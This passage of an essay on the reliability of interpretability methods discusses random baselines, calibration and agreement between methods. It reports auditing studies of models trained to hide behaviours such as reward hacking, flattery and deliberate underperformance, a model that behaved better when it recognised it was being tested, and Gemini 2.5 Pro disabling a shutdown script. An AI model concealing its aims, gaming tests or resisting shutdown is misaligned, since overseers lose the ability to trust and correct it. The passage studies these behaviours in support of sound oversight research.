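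The best-known warning comes from neuroscience. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts how, in 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis separately tested each of the many small blocks, called voxels, into which a scan divides the brain. Because it did not correct for the number of tests, it identified some of the salmon's voxels as significantly related to the task.

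The same paper reports a similar result with BERT, a language model, after replacing its trained weights with random ones. Although the randomised model had learned nothing about sentiment, some summary measures of its activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual 5% significance level. Correcting for the number of tests would probably leave none of these correlations significant.

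A higher threshold will not solve every case, because probes can recover many properties from randomised networks with accuracy far above chance. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so a probe can learn to separate reviews containing "awful" from reviews containing "wonderful" using information that is in the activations but did not come from training.

### Choosing what to compare with

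*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore proposes comparing a trained network with randomised ones instead of with chance. Researchers would run the same method on networks with the same architecture but random weights, and see how often the result was as strong. By luck alone, a trained network would score higher than all of 20 randomised ones at most 1 time in 21, or just under 5 per cent of the time. Neuroscientists cannot make a copy of a subject's brain that has learned nothing, but interpretability researchers can make an untrained copy of a network in moments. They can also randomise a single block of layers to find out where a pattern arises, or use a copy saved partway through training to find out when.

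Whether a concept is detected can depend on the comparison used. *PhysSAE* (2026) examines networks trained to solve equations from physics, in which concepts such as the slope of a solution vary smoothly over space and time. One common check is to shuffle a concept's values among the points and see whether its link with the activations disappears. Shuffling also destroys smoothness, so any smooth concept would pass easily, and every concept in the study passed by more than five standard deviations. The study therefore used a harder comparison, running the whole analysis on five untrained networks and at least 15 that had learned to solve other equations. It counted a result from the network under study only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of the results from these comparison networks.

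*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tests whether interpretability methods can reveal quirks that researchers have trained into small language models. On prompts specific to a quirk's trigger, the sparse autoencoder measure rose above the noise level. It also did so in the original model, which had no quirk, so the rise was not evidence of one. Without that comparison, researchers could have mistaken the rise for a sign of the quirk.

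*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls passing such comparisons "a low bar", since several incompatible explanations may all pass. But the comparisons are useful even to people who doubt that networks have one right set of features. If a method reports a pattern just as readily in a random network, the pattern is no evidence of what the trained network has learned.

### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

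Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared sparse autoencoders trained on the original Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion weights) with autoencoders trained on versions of those models with random weights. For each autoencoder, another language model wrote descriptions of 100 features. That language model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a text had activated the feature.

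The scores for trained and randomised models were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. The control's scores were close to chance, so the scoring method does not always produce high scores.

Random networks can score well because they preserve some of the structure of the text. If a vector is the sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a fixed matrix gives a sum of the same number of new directions. A randomised network therefore still represents each occurrence of "Paris" in roughly the same way, and an autoencoder can find a direction for it. The description "the word Paris" would then be correct, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the network had learned something about Paris.

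Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the randomised models, features at every depth tended to respond to one token or a few. In the trained models, features in later layers were less tied to particular tokens, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract things.

Two earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random networks. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that interpretability scores separated the two well in single-layer models. Karvonen and colleagues found in 2024 that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for randomised versions of their smallest models, which fits Bricken's result. Heap and colleagues suggest that chess is different because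 its useful concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the way most language concepts are.

Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score does not show that sparse autoencoders find anything in trained networks beyond what they find in random ones. They do not conclude that the autoencoders find nothing more. The paper's original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, sounded more like a criticism of the autoencoders than the current title, which is aimed at the scores.

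Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They first tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions, some much more common than others. All four types accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were common ones. So an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well and still miss most of the directions that produced them.

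They then tested real language models, restricting parts of the autoencoder to random values. In one version, the dictionary directions started at random and could turn by no more than about 37 degrees during training. The restricted autoencoders did nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests.

| Test | Restricted autoencoder | Ordinary autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in activations explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
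| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from a feature | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted versions were less random than these figures suggest. A direction that has turned by 37 degrees can have a component of 0.6 along a direction that training has chosen, which leaves a good deal of room for learning. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the variation explained fell to 0.58 and the editing score to around 0.6. Only the results for predicting a concept remained about as good. They attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of entries will match a concept by chance, as in the problem of 100,000 features. Like Heap and colleagues, they present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders. *Evaluating the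 Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports a more extreme failure with image networks, where an untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on one measure.

One test did distinguish a trained network from a random one. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each from a different random start, and checked how often each feature reappeared. About 52 per cent of features had a close match in at least 95 per cent of the other autoencoders, and about 10 per cent had one in at most 5 per cent. When they repeated the procedure on GPT-2 with random weights, the share of features that kept reappearing fell sharply. Automatically written descriptions of the random network's features could still score highly, so the descriptions alone would not have distinguished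 the two networks.

The features that rarely reappeared in the trained model were also less important to it. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of these as stable features and still did less damage to the model's predictions. Reappearance is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned than a plausible description is. But the comparison with random weights covers only GPT-2, and some of the features that failed to reappear may be different ways of dividing up the same real structure.

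### Which warrants return

Researchers who read a value directly from a neural network don't need most of the usual safeguards against missing a signal or imagining one. They don't need a second recorder to confirm that an activation was 3.7, or a statistical argument to show that the number stood out from noise. They still have to rule out errors, but these are mostly software errors, such as copying the wrong layer or comparing runs with different batch sizes.

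Detecting a feature requires the same warrants. The statistical threshold has to rise with the number of features tested. Just as a chemist discounts the solvent's spectrum, interpretability researchers should expect almost any transformer, trained or not, to yield features for single tokens, and should discount these known artefacts before attributing features to training. Galileo's kind of argument, from a pattern in the results, also has a counterpart. In Heap and colleagues' trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers, a pattern that random weights did not produce.

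This changes the argument for a reversal but doesn't refute it. The main obstacle may well be interpreting the reading, but part of that obstacle is detection. Researchers have to ask whether a feature is real or an artefact, as microscopists did with their globules. They need even more care when they report an absence. Someone who finds no sign of deception in a network has to say which inputs they ran and show that their method would have detected deception if it were there.

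## Whether calibration and agreement still work

To show that a method would have found deception, a researcher has to try it on a network they already know to be deceptive. Physicists similarly test a new spectrometer on hydrogen, whose spectrum they already know. This is calibration, and it is harder when nobody has observed the phenomenon before. The sociologist Harry Collins argued in *Changing Order* (1985) that scientists may then be caught in a circle, which he called the experimenters' regress. They judge an instrument by whether it gives correct results, but they need a good instrument to find out which results are correct.

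### Gravitational waves and a heavy neutrino

Collins's main example was the early search for gravitational waves. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected them with a heavy aluminium bar, which should vibrate slightly when a wave passes. He reported about seven pulses a day, more than a thousand times the rate physicists expected. Six other experiments found nothing. Whether Weber or his critics had the good detector depended on whether waves were reaching the Earth at that rate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Collins thinks scientists escape the regress by negotiation, which depends on their careers and social interests as well as their ideas. Collins has since written that he never accused Weber's critics of irrationality.

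Allan Franklin thinks the critics had better reasons than that. *Doing Much About Nothing* (Franklin, 2004) describes how physicists use a surrogate signal, which they can produce at will and which affects the apparatus as the real signal would. Weber's critics sent pulses of sound energy into their bars and detected them. Weber admitted that his own experiment was twenty times less efficient at detecting such pulses, but he replied that real gravitational waves produced longer pulses, which his method of analysis suited better. The critics then applied his method to their own data and still found no waves.

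A later case shows what a good surrogate can do. In 1985 a physicist named Simpson reported signs of a heavy neutrino, which would put a small kink in the energy spectrum of electrons from radioactive decay. A group at Argonne National Laboratory looked for the kink using radioactive sulphur. To find out whether they could have missed it, they added a little radioactive carbon, which distorts the spectrum in a similar way. A separate measurement showed that carbon accounted for 1.34 per cent of the decays, and their analysis gave 1.4 per cent, with an uncertainty of 0.1. When they analysed sulphur alone, the heavy neutrino's share was −0.04 per cent, with two uncertainties of 0.08 each. The experiments that had reported the particle put its share at nearly 1 per cent.

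The carbon made the test convincing because its distortion was smoother than a kink and so harder to detect. An earlier group at Caltech had used a less satisfactory surrogate, covering a tenth of their detector with thin aluminium foil and expecting this to imitate a 1 per cent share of heavy neutrinos. They saw a kink, but it had the wrong shape and corresponded to a share of 2.5 per cent. Franklin remarks that someone could still wonder whether the apparatus would have detected a 1 per cent share.

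Collins argues that calibration need not end the regress, because a critic can always ask whether the surrogate really mimics the target. Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept that an artificial pulse was like a gravitational wave. Franklin answers that "a force is a force", and that in most physics experiments nobody has reason to doubt the surrogate. Boyd takes a middle position in *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (2021), arguing that calibration is not circular, because it uses a signal other than the one the experimenters are looking for, but that it depends on earlier assumptions. Scientists adopt these assumptions provisionally and revise them if results go against them.

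### Networks with known contents

Interpretability researchers face the regress when they ask whether a method finds the true circuit in a network. *InterpBench* (2024) points out that nobody knows the true circuits of the models people care about, so no checking procedure can be validated on them. Researchers have therefore built several kinds of surrogate.

The simplest surrogate is a set of artificial activations built from known directions, like those Korznikov and colleagues made. The best type of sparse autoencoder found fewer than half of the directions when some were much more common than others, but 99.9 per cent when all were equally common. Another type closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions in this easier test. A single figure for how well a method works therefore means little without a description of the surrogate.

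*SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a more realistic version. It has 16,384 known directions, some of which tend to occur together or form hierarchies, as "poodle" and "dog" might. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses this benchmark to calibrate the scores used to rate autoencoders. It trains autoencoders on the artificial data, measures how well each recovers the known directions, and checks whether the usual scores rise and fall with this true quality. Nobody can do this with a language model, because there is no true quality to compare with the scores.

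Artificial activations have features but do not compute anything. *Tracr* (2023) offers a surrogate that does compute, using a compiler that turns a written program into the weights of a transformer. If the program sorts a list, researchers know which part of the network does each step and can check whether a method for finding circuits finds the right parts. But a compiled network may be a poor imitation of a trained one, as the foil was of a neutrino. *InterpBench* tries to reduce the difference by training networks to carry out a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary networks.

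### Auditing games

None of these surrogates has a hidden aim. To make one that does, researchers train a language model to behave in some undesirable way and to conceal it. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with laboratory mice. In an auditing game, people who don't know which behavior was planted try to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in how it was scored during training. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

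Human auditors cannot replay a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from made-up documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using one of two methods. The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if any of them was right.

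The auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone, and between 52 and 58 per cent with the best tools. These tools all used a second language model to write prompts that got the model to produce varied text, and none used the network's internals. Tools that used activations gave mixed results. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that were trained from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, but made the auditor slightly worse on models with the stronger training.

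Sparse autoencoders helped little overall, but there were exceptions. In a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, they showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. The auditor asked about these and identified the behaviour in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the autoencoders. The auditor missed the meaning of a clue about another model, which cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

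Auditing games therefore calibrate a whole procedure, including whoever interprets the clues. If an audit fails, the tool may have detected nothing, or the auditor may not have known how to use what it detected. The games also offer one way out of Collins's circle. Collins accepted that people could easily tell whether a certain kind of laser worked, because a working one could vaporise concrete. Similarly, once a tool has suggested that a model is biased against regulation, anyone can check by questioning the model.

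### Whether success carries over

It is harder to tell whether a tool that finds planted behaviours would also find one that arose in ordinary training. The auditor's average success rate across all tools was 51.3 per cent on the easiest type of model and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. Both types had the same 14 behaviours and differed only in how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained them. They say that nobody knows which type most resembles future models, and recommend testing tools on many types.

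Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Minder and colleagues' finding that the narrow training used to plant them changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A behaviour that developed gradually, from many sources, might be more spread out.

But planted behaviours can also be too hard to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) suspected that planting them damages the model in ways that affect the tools. Another team had trained 80 small models to follow hidden rules, such as when to buy a car. Wang, Bau and Wallace used a different method to train new versions that follow the same rules. The originals held conversations about 86 per cent as well as the model they came from, and scored 47 per cent on a measure of how natural their written reasoning was. The new versions were significantly closer to normal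 on both.

Wang and colleagues then tried nine interpretability tools on both sets. One of them, the logit lens, treats the vector at a middle layer as if it came from the last layer and converts it into next-token probabilities. It improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. When they reanalysed 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens also worked better on models that did better on a test of general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These are correlations, and training methods differ in other ways too, but they suggest that some tools have failed on model organisms because the organisms were damaged.

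Success or failure at detecting a planted behaviour doesn't necessarily carry over to naturally acquired ones. The Argonne physicists knew what shape of kink a heavy neutrino would produce, so they could argue that their surrogate was harder to detect than the real thing. Interpretability researchers can't make a comparable prediction about what a naturally acquired hidden aim would look like inside a network. Collins's objection is therefore stronger here than it was against Weber's critics, who at least knew that a gravitational wave would exert a force.

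### A control that scored below the null

Another option is to calibrate on something known within the network under study. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports the results of a research programme that did this. The programme studied how chat models represent moral content and what determines whether they refuse a request. One question was whether the direction associated with refusal is part of the model's representation of moral content.

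A researcher records activations on texts with different moral content and subtracts one average from another to get a direction. Several such directions define a three-dimensional space within the much larger space of activations. The score for any other direction of length 1 is the length of its projection onto that space, which is 1 if the direction lies entirely inside the space and 0 if it is at right angles to it. A low score for refusal would seem to show that refusal is separate from moral content.

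Reblitz-Richardson compared this with two other scores. The positive control measured each moral direction against the remaining ones, which should give a high score. The null comparison used random directions with the same overall pattern of variation as the activations. At the last token before the reply in the model OLMo-3-Instruct, the positive control scored between 0.40 and 0.47, below the 95th percentile of random directions, 0.557.

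Directions known to be moral therefore did not stand out from random ones. If refusal had also scored low at this token, the result would not have shown whether refusal and moral content were separate, because moral content scored low there.

The cause was that activations at this token vary in very few ways. Reblitz-Richardson measured this with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

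where each λ is the variance along one of a set of directions at right angles. If four directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 4. If two directions have variances of 9 and 1, it is 100/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along one of them. At the problematic token the ratio was 14.7. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction typically casts a shadow of about √(3/n) on a three-dimensional space, which for 14.7 is 0.45. A typical random direction therefore scores about as high as the moral ones did. Averaged over the words of the request, the activations had a ratio of about 40, which gives a typical random score of 0.27 and leaves a real moral direction more room to stand out.

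Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly low ratio at the corresponding token in all four models. But in one, GPT-OSS-20B, the positive control scored 0.53 against a null of 0.48, so the measurement could still work there. A rule that rejected every position with a low ratio would have wrongly rejected this one. The positive control is the better test, and researchers have to run it at the position where they want to measure. If calibration doesn't carry over from one token to the next in a single network, researchers can't assume it carries over from a planted behaviour to a natural one.

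### Parts that add up to three times the whole

The same programme made a different kind of error when it tried to attribute the refusal direction to individual components. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can calculate how much each attention head and MLP contributes along a direction. The sum of these contributions divided by the total should be 1, but in OLMo-3 it was 3.05.

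Most models rescale the vectors before they enter an attention or MLP block, but OLMo-3 rescales the block's output, just before adding it to the residual stream. The calculation had used the larger numbers from before the rescaling. The existing check required only that the sum be at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. With the rescaling included, the sum was 0.9999. The new check also has an upper limit of 1.10.

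Dividing every contribution by three would not have corrected them, because the rescaling differs between blocks. The correction raised the share credited to the MLPs from 0.23 to 0.384. Someone who looked only at which parts mattered most could have drawn the wrong conclusion from numbers that seemed reasonable.

From these and other failures, Reblitz-Richardson derives four checks.

| Check | Case where it mattered |
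|---|---|
| Compare the score with a null and a positive control | The moral directions that scored no better than random ones |
| If a result is erratic, see whether the same experiment gives a steady result for a different outcome | In Llama, effects on refusal varied in sign but effects on moral judgement were steady; the refusal score was already near its maximum and had no room to rise |
| Calculate the smallest detectable effect before running the experiment | A ratio had an uncertainty range from −2.3 to 4.9, and no feasible number of extra examples would have narrowed it enough |
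| State whether the measurement comes before or after the layer where the model settles its decision | A difference of 1.03 between two models at layer 16 shrank to 0.26 at layer 12, before either had decided |

The evidence for these checks comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of the four models. Reblitz-Richardson also admits that the list contains only the failures somebody caught. One was in the programme's earlier paper, which reported that late layers were 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones. Most of that difference came from the larger activations in late layers, and correcting for their size reduced the ratio to about 2. The mistake was found through a fresh reading of the results after publication, not through the checks.

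### When two methods share their mistakes

Calibration tests one method at a time. Agreement between methods is persuasive because different instruments tend to go wrong in different ways. Ronald Drever, one of Weber's critics, admitted in 1974 that every gravitational wave experiment had a loophole. His own experiment was not very sensitive to long pulses, and others might have missed pulses of an unusual shape. But he thought that "because they are different, most loopholes are closed".

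Agreement between instruments is weaker evidence when the instruments are similar. Several groups reported the heavy neutrino after 1985, but all of them used solid-state detectors. Much of the evidence against it came from magnetic spectrometers, and physicists worried that one type of apparatus was creating the kink attributed to the neutrino or that the other was hiding it. More positive results from solid-state detectors could not settle the question. The Argonne result against the neutrino was so damaging partly because it also came from a solid-state detector.

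Two analyses of a neural network are in some ways more alike than two solid-state detectors. They usually start from the same activations, recorded on the same texts. Sharing the activations is harmless in itself because they are exact, but a peculiarity in the choice of texts will affect both analyses. The methods may also share assumptions. Probes and sparse autoencoders both identify directions in the activations, so if the network represents something in another way, both may miss it or produce the same misleading substitute.

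Suppose two methods each give a certain false result for 10 per cent of networks. If their errors have unrelated causes, both will give it for about 1 per cent. If all the errors come from one shared assumption, both will give it for the same 10 per cent, and the second method adds nothing. Agreement between autoencoders that differ only in their random seed therefore shows that a result is stable, but it is not a test of their shared assumptions. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, for example, a researcher who relied on the agreement between four types of autoencoder would have concluded that the rare directions did not exist.

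In discussing the failed control, Reblitz-Richardson does not present three similar results as independent estimates that agree. The typical random score predicted from the participation ratio is 0.45, which is close to the null's 0.557 and to a range of 0.41 to 0.51 from another null. Reblitz-Richardson calls the comparison only "a consistency check that the numbers are the right size", since 0.45 is a typical value and 0.557 is a 95th percentile.

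For networks, two methods count as independent only if no single false assumption is likely to lead both to the same wrong answer. Using different software or another training run does not guarantee this. It helps more to combine methods that use different kinds of evidence, such as weights, activations, training data and the model's written output, or that rely on different assumptions about the form of a representation.

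Methods with different assumptions can be useful even when they disagree. In the model Qwen, one number in each vector accounted for 59 per cent of the variation in the activations, so nearly all random directions lined up with it and the null rose to 0.92. Reblitz-Richardson tried two repairs. One rescaled every number to have the same spread, and the other removed the few numbers that dominated. In one measurement of refusal, the first repair gave a score of 0.20 against 0.10 for the controls, and the second gave 0.21 against 0.45 to 0.55 for the controls. Refusal therefore seemed to be related to moral content under the first repair but not under the second. A researcher who had tried only one repair would have had a clear result and no reason to doubt it. Reblitz-Richardson concluded that neither repair could fix the measurement, and that it had to be made at another position or with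 the text in another format.

*AuditBench* allows a broader comparison because every tool had the same target. The table shows how many of 16 runs succeeded for the model trained on documents to be sceptical of AI regulation.

| Tool | Evidence it uses | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | What the model writes | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations | 8 |
| Activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words | Activations | 14 |
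| Continuing the opening of a reply, with varied prompts | What the model writes | 15 |
| Continuing plain text, with varied prompts | What the model writes | 15 |

The last two tools don't depend on assumptions about directions or features, so their agreement with the autoencoder is stronger evidence than agreement from a second autoencoder would be. But the tools may still share a source of error. The model learned its behaviour from documents about that behaviour, and such training can leave readable traces in both a model's activations and the text it produces. All the tools could have been detecting the subject of the documents. Here the agreement was not misleading, because the planted behaviour was known and the auditor confirmed it by questioning the model. In a model without planted behaviour, a researcher might mistake traces of what the model had read for evidence of how it tends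 to behave.

Disagreement between tools is also hard to interpret. Another model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. None of the tools that used activations helped the auditor find this behavior, but a tool that had the model write the user's side of the conversation helped the auditor find it in 15 of 16 runs. Researchers who required confirmation from the activations would have rejected a correct answer.

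### Known arithmetic and unproved assumptions

The last of these three warrants is a well-supported theory of the apparatus. People trust electron microscopes partly because physicists understand how electrons behave in them. The theory doesn't have to be perfect, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing Hacking's views. Biologists kept trusting their microscopes after Ernst Abbe showed that diffraction was important to how the instruments worked, which earlier users had not understood.

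Interpretability researchers have one large advantage over microscopists. They know every step of the arithmetic that produces an activation, so they can check their calculations more exactly than most microscopists can check their optics. They can still apply this knowledge wrongly. The calculation for OLMo-3 left out a rescaling, but the rescaling was in the model's code, and including it brought the sum to within a hundredth of a per cent of the right answer.

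But a sparse autoencoder, as an instrument, depends on more than arithmetic. It also depends on the idea that an activation is a sum of a few directions from a fixed dictionary. Barez and colleagues list two parts of this idea, superposition and the claim that concepts correspond to directions, among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability. They treat the relation between interpretation and truth as an open problem. Anyone can check how closely an autoencoder's sum matches an activation, but a close match doesn't by itself show that the network represents things as such sums.

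The encyclopedia's notes on experiment distinguish the theory of an apparatus from the theory of the phenomenon, though the notes add that the two cannot always be separated. They are mostly separate for an electron microscope, because the physics of electron beams includes no claims about what cells contain. A sparse autoencoder treats a network's representations as sums of directions, which describes both how the tool works and what it is built to find. The tool will still produce a dictionary even if networks do not represent things this way.

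Calibrating a method on artificial activations can't establish that it works on real networks, because researchers build those activations from directions, as the method assumes. A poor result shows that the method can fail even when its assumptions are true, but a good result shows only that it would work if networks were like the artificial data.

Physicists have sometimes had to adjust an apparatus and their theory of it together. When Giacomo Morpurgo looked for particles with a fraction of an electron's charge, his first measurements showed charges of every size. After he moved two metal plates further apart, he found only whole multiples of the electron's charge and concluded that the apparatus was working. The sociologist Andrew Pickering thought Morpurgo had adjusted the apparatus until it fitted a theory he was willing to accept. Franklin and Perovic reply that Morpurgo had a better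 reason: experiments since Millikan's had found whole multiples, so an apparatus that could not reproduce them was faulty.

Interpretability researchers also adjust their tools, for example by changing the size of a dictionary or the penalty until the features make sense. Planted behaviours can serve the same role for auditing tools as Millikan's result, and Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of their models in this way while developing their tools. The claim that features are directions has no comparable check, because there is no established result about natural language models that a tool must reproduce. Researchers cannot just drop the assumption either, because Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a flexible enough map can match a network to any algorithm for its task. That is a good reason to restrict the form a representation may take, but not a reason to think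 that directions are the right restriction.

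## Whether successful control shows that an interpretation is right

Researchers can use calibration and agreement to check an interpretation before anyone relies on it. Intervention, the first of Hacking's two reasons for trusting a microscope, tests an interpretation by using it. If a researcher labels a direction "refusal" and can then make a model refuse or comply by moving its activations along that direction, the label seems to be right.

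Two positions draw stronger conclusions from such successes than most scientists would. Entity realism, Hacking's own view, is that anything people can reliably use to produce effects is real. In pragmatic interpretability, a recent movement in AI research, researchers judge work on a network by whether it helps with a useful task. In its extreme form, the position is that success is the only justification such work needs, whatever the features turn out to be.

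### Spraying electrons

Gelfert (2003), in *Manipulative success and the unreal*, recounts the experiment that convinced Hacking. Physicists at Stanford University were looking for charges smaller than an electron's on a metal ball. They first sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons, the electron's positive counterparts, to cancel any existing charge. The ball's behaviour changed as they expected. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real".

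Hacking's main example was PEGGY II, an electron gun that physicists built to study the weak nuclear force. Its designers relied on a few well-established facts about electrons, which Hacking called home truths. Sidzińska, in *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism*, stresses Hacking's point that physicists were already treating electrons as equipment rather than as a hypothesis when they built the gun. They did not see it work and then infer that electrons exist. Hacking added that the gun would still work if the theory of electrons needed radical revision.

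The view doesn't cover things like distant galaxies, which nobody can use as tools. Defenders reply that manipulating something is enough to show that it is real, but isn't required. Philosophers also disagree about how the argument works. *What is Hacking's argument for entity realism?* (2016) offers five readings, one of which is a no-miracles argument. The version most relevant to instruments is about belief instead of reality. Sidzińska describes Mauricio Suárez as arguing that people have a special kind of warrant for believing in a thing when they believe that they are manipulating it.

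### Success at a task

Nanda and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, explain why their team at Google DeepMind stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for a goal they care about, and use whatever method works best on it.

Barez and colleagues take their leading example from Anthropic. The company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved 0 per cent of the time on existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being evaluated, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Barez and colleagues note that the intervention does not fully explain how the awareness works, but that it was enough to change the model's behaviour in a way that mattered for safety. The experiment also comes close to Hacking's standard, because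 the researchers used the vector as a tool for studying something else.

Sometimes the best method is to work with a model's text rather than its activations. Nanda and colleagues investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after being asked to allow the shutdown. They read the model's reasoning and suspected that the cause was confusion over two conflicting instructions, one to finish some maths problems and one to accept shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

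Medicine offers some support for the extreme form of pragmatism. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that a drug can win approval without a complete account of how it acts on the body, as long as trials show what it does to patients. By the same reasoning, if a steering vector reliably reduced harmful answers, a company could use it without settling what it represents. The disputes about the right decomposition would not matter, and if two dictionaries worked equally well, the company could use either.

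Nanda and colleagues don't go this far. They warn that a method can succeed on a proxy task without achieving the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions can do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They also accept testing a prediction about a model as a proxy task, so understanding can still be the aim of their approach.

### Holes and share prices

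Gelfert objects that entity realism lets in too much. Some earlier critics had complained that it excludes too much, and others had doubted that success in manipulating things is better evidence than success in explaining them. Gelfert's examples are quasi-particles, collective effects of many particles that physicists treat as single particles. A familiar kind is the hole, a place in a semiconductor where an electron is missing. When a neighbouring electron fills the gap, the gap moves the other way, so the hole travels like a positively charged particle. Engineers add holes to silicon, drive them with electric fields and build transistors that depend on them. By Hacking's standard, quasi-particles should be real, but Gelfert considers them illusions.

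Gelfert's underlying worry is about inferring a single kind of thing from individual successes. He imagines that something in London's water drove many people to violence, and that each of them committed one of the murders attributed to Jack the Ripper. The police would have been right about each death but wrong that one person was responsible for them all. Similarly, a series of successful manipulations may not all involve the same kind of thing.

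Defenders have several answers. The blog post *Are quasi-particles real?* (2010) endorses the philosopher Brigitte Falkenburg's comparison of a quasi-particle to a share price. A share price depends entirely on what many traders do, but people can still lose real money when it falls. Sidzińska argues that manipulating something does not require much theoretical precision. If so, an engineer who drives a hole across a chip is manipulating something real, even if "particle" is a poor description of it. *Making the unreal real* mentions stricter proposals, under which an entity should also be observable, countable and persistent.

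Falkenburg's answer suits neural networks well. Nobody thinks a feature exists apart from the network's numbers, so calling it only a pattern in them is no objection. The Ripper problem is harder to answer. A researcher who steers "refusal" may be moving several things that happen to have similar effects. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, cite later studies that found geometrically distinct refusal directions with similar effects. Persistence is also a problem, because many autoencoder features do not reappear when the random seed changes.

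### Pushing is too easy

Interventions on a network also differ from Hacking's because they cannot fail in the same way. If there had been no electrons, or if they had behaved very differently, the electron gun would have sent nothing to the target. A researcher can always add a vector to a network's activations, because the researcher makes the vector and the computer will add any list of numbers.

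A little geometry shows how much this matters. Suppose a model chooses between two answers according to how far its final vector extends along a direction u. Pushing the vector a distance α along another direction v changes that score by

α × (u · v)

where u and v both have length 1. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the overlap u · v between u and a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in size. Pushing along the random direction therefore has the same effect as pushing along u, provided the researcher pushes about 64 times as hard and in the right sense. Almost any direction can change the answer. In a real network, later layers do not respond in simple proportion, but the lesson is the same: an effect means little until we know how hard the researcher pushed and what other directions would have done.

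Well-known demonstrations have set features far above their observed values. Ronge and colleagues describe one from 2024, in which Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a "transit infrastructure" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and set it to five times the highest value observed in a sample of text. When they asked the model for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, its first suggestion changed from walking to walking across the bridge. The change fits the feature's label, but no text in the sample had put the model in that state.

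An intervention can mislead even when every value looks ordinary. In 2023 Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that affects subspace patching, in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along certain directions. The chosen direction may be a combination of two others, one that carries the information but has no effect on the output and one that affects the output but is normally dormant. The patch then changes the output through a pathway that the model was not using, as with the disconnected gender neuron described earlier.

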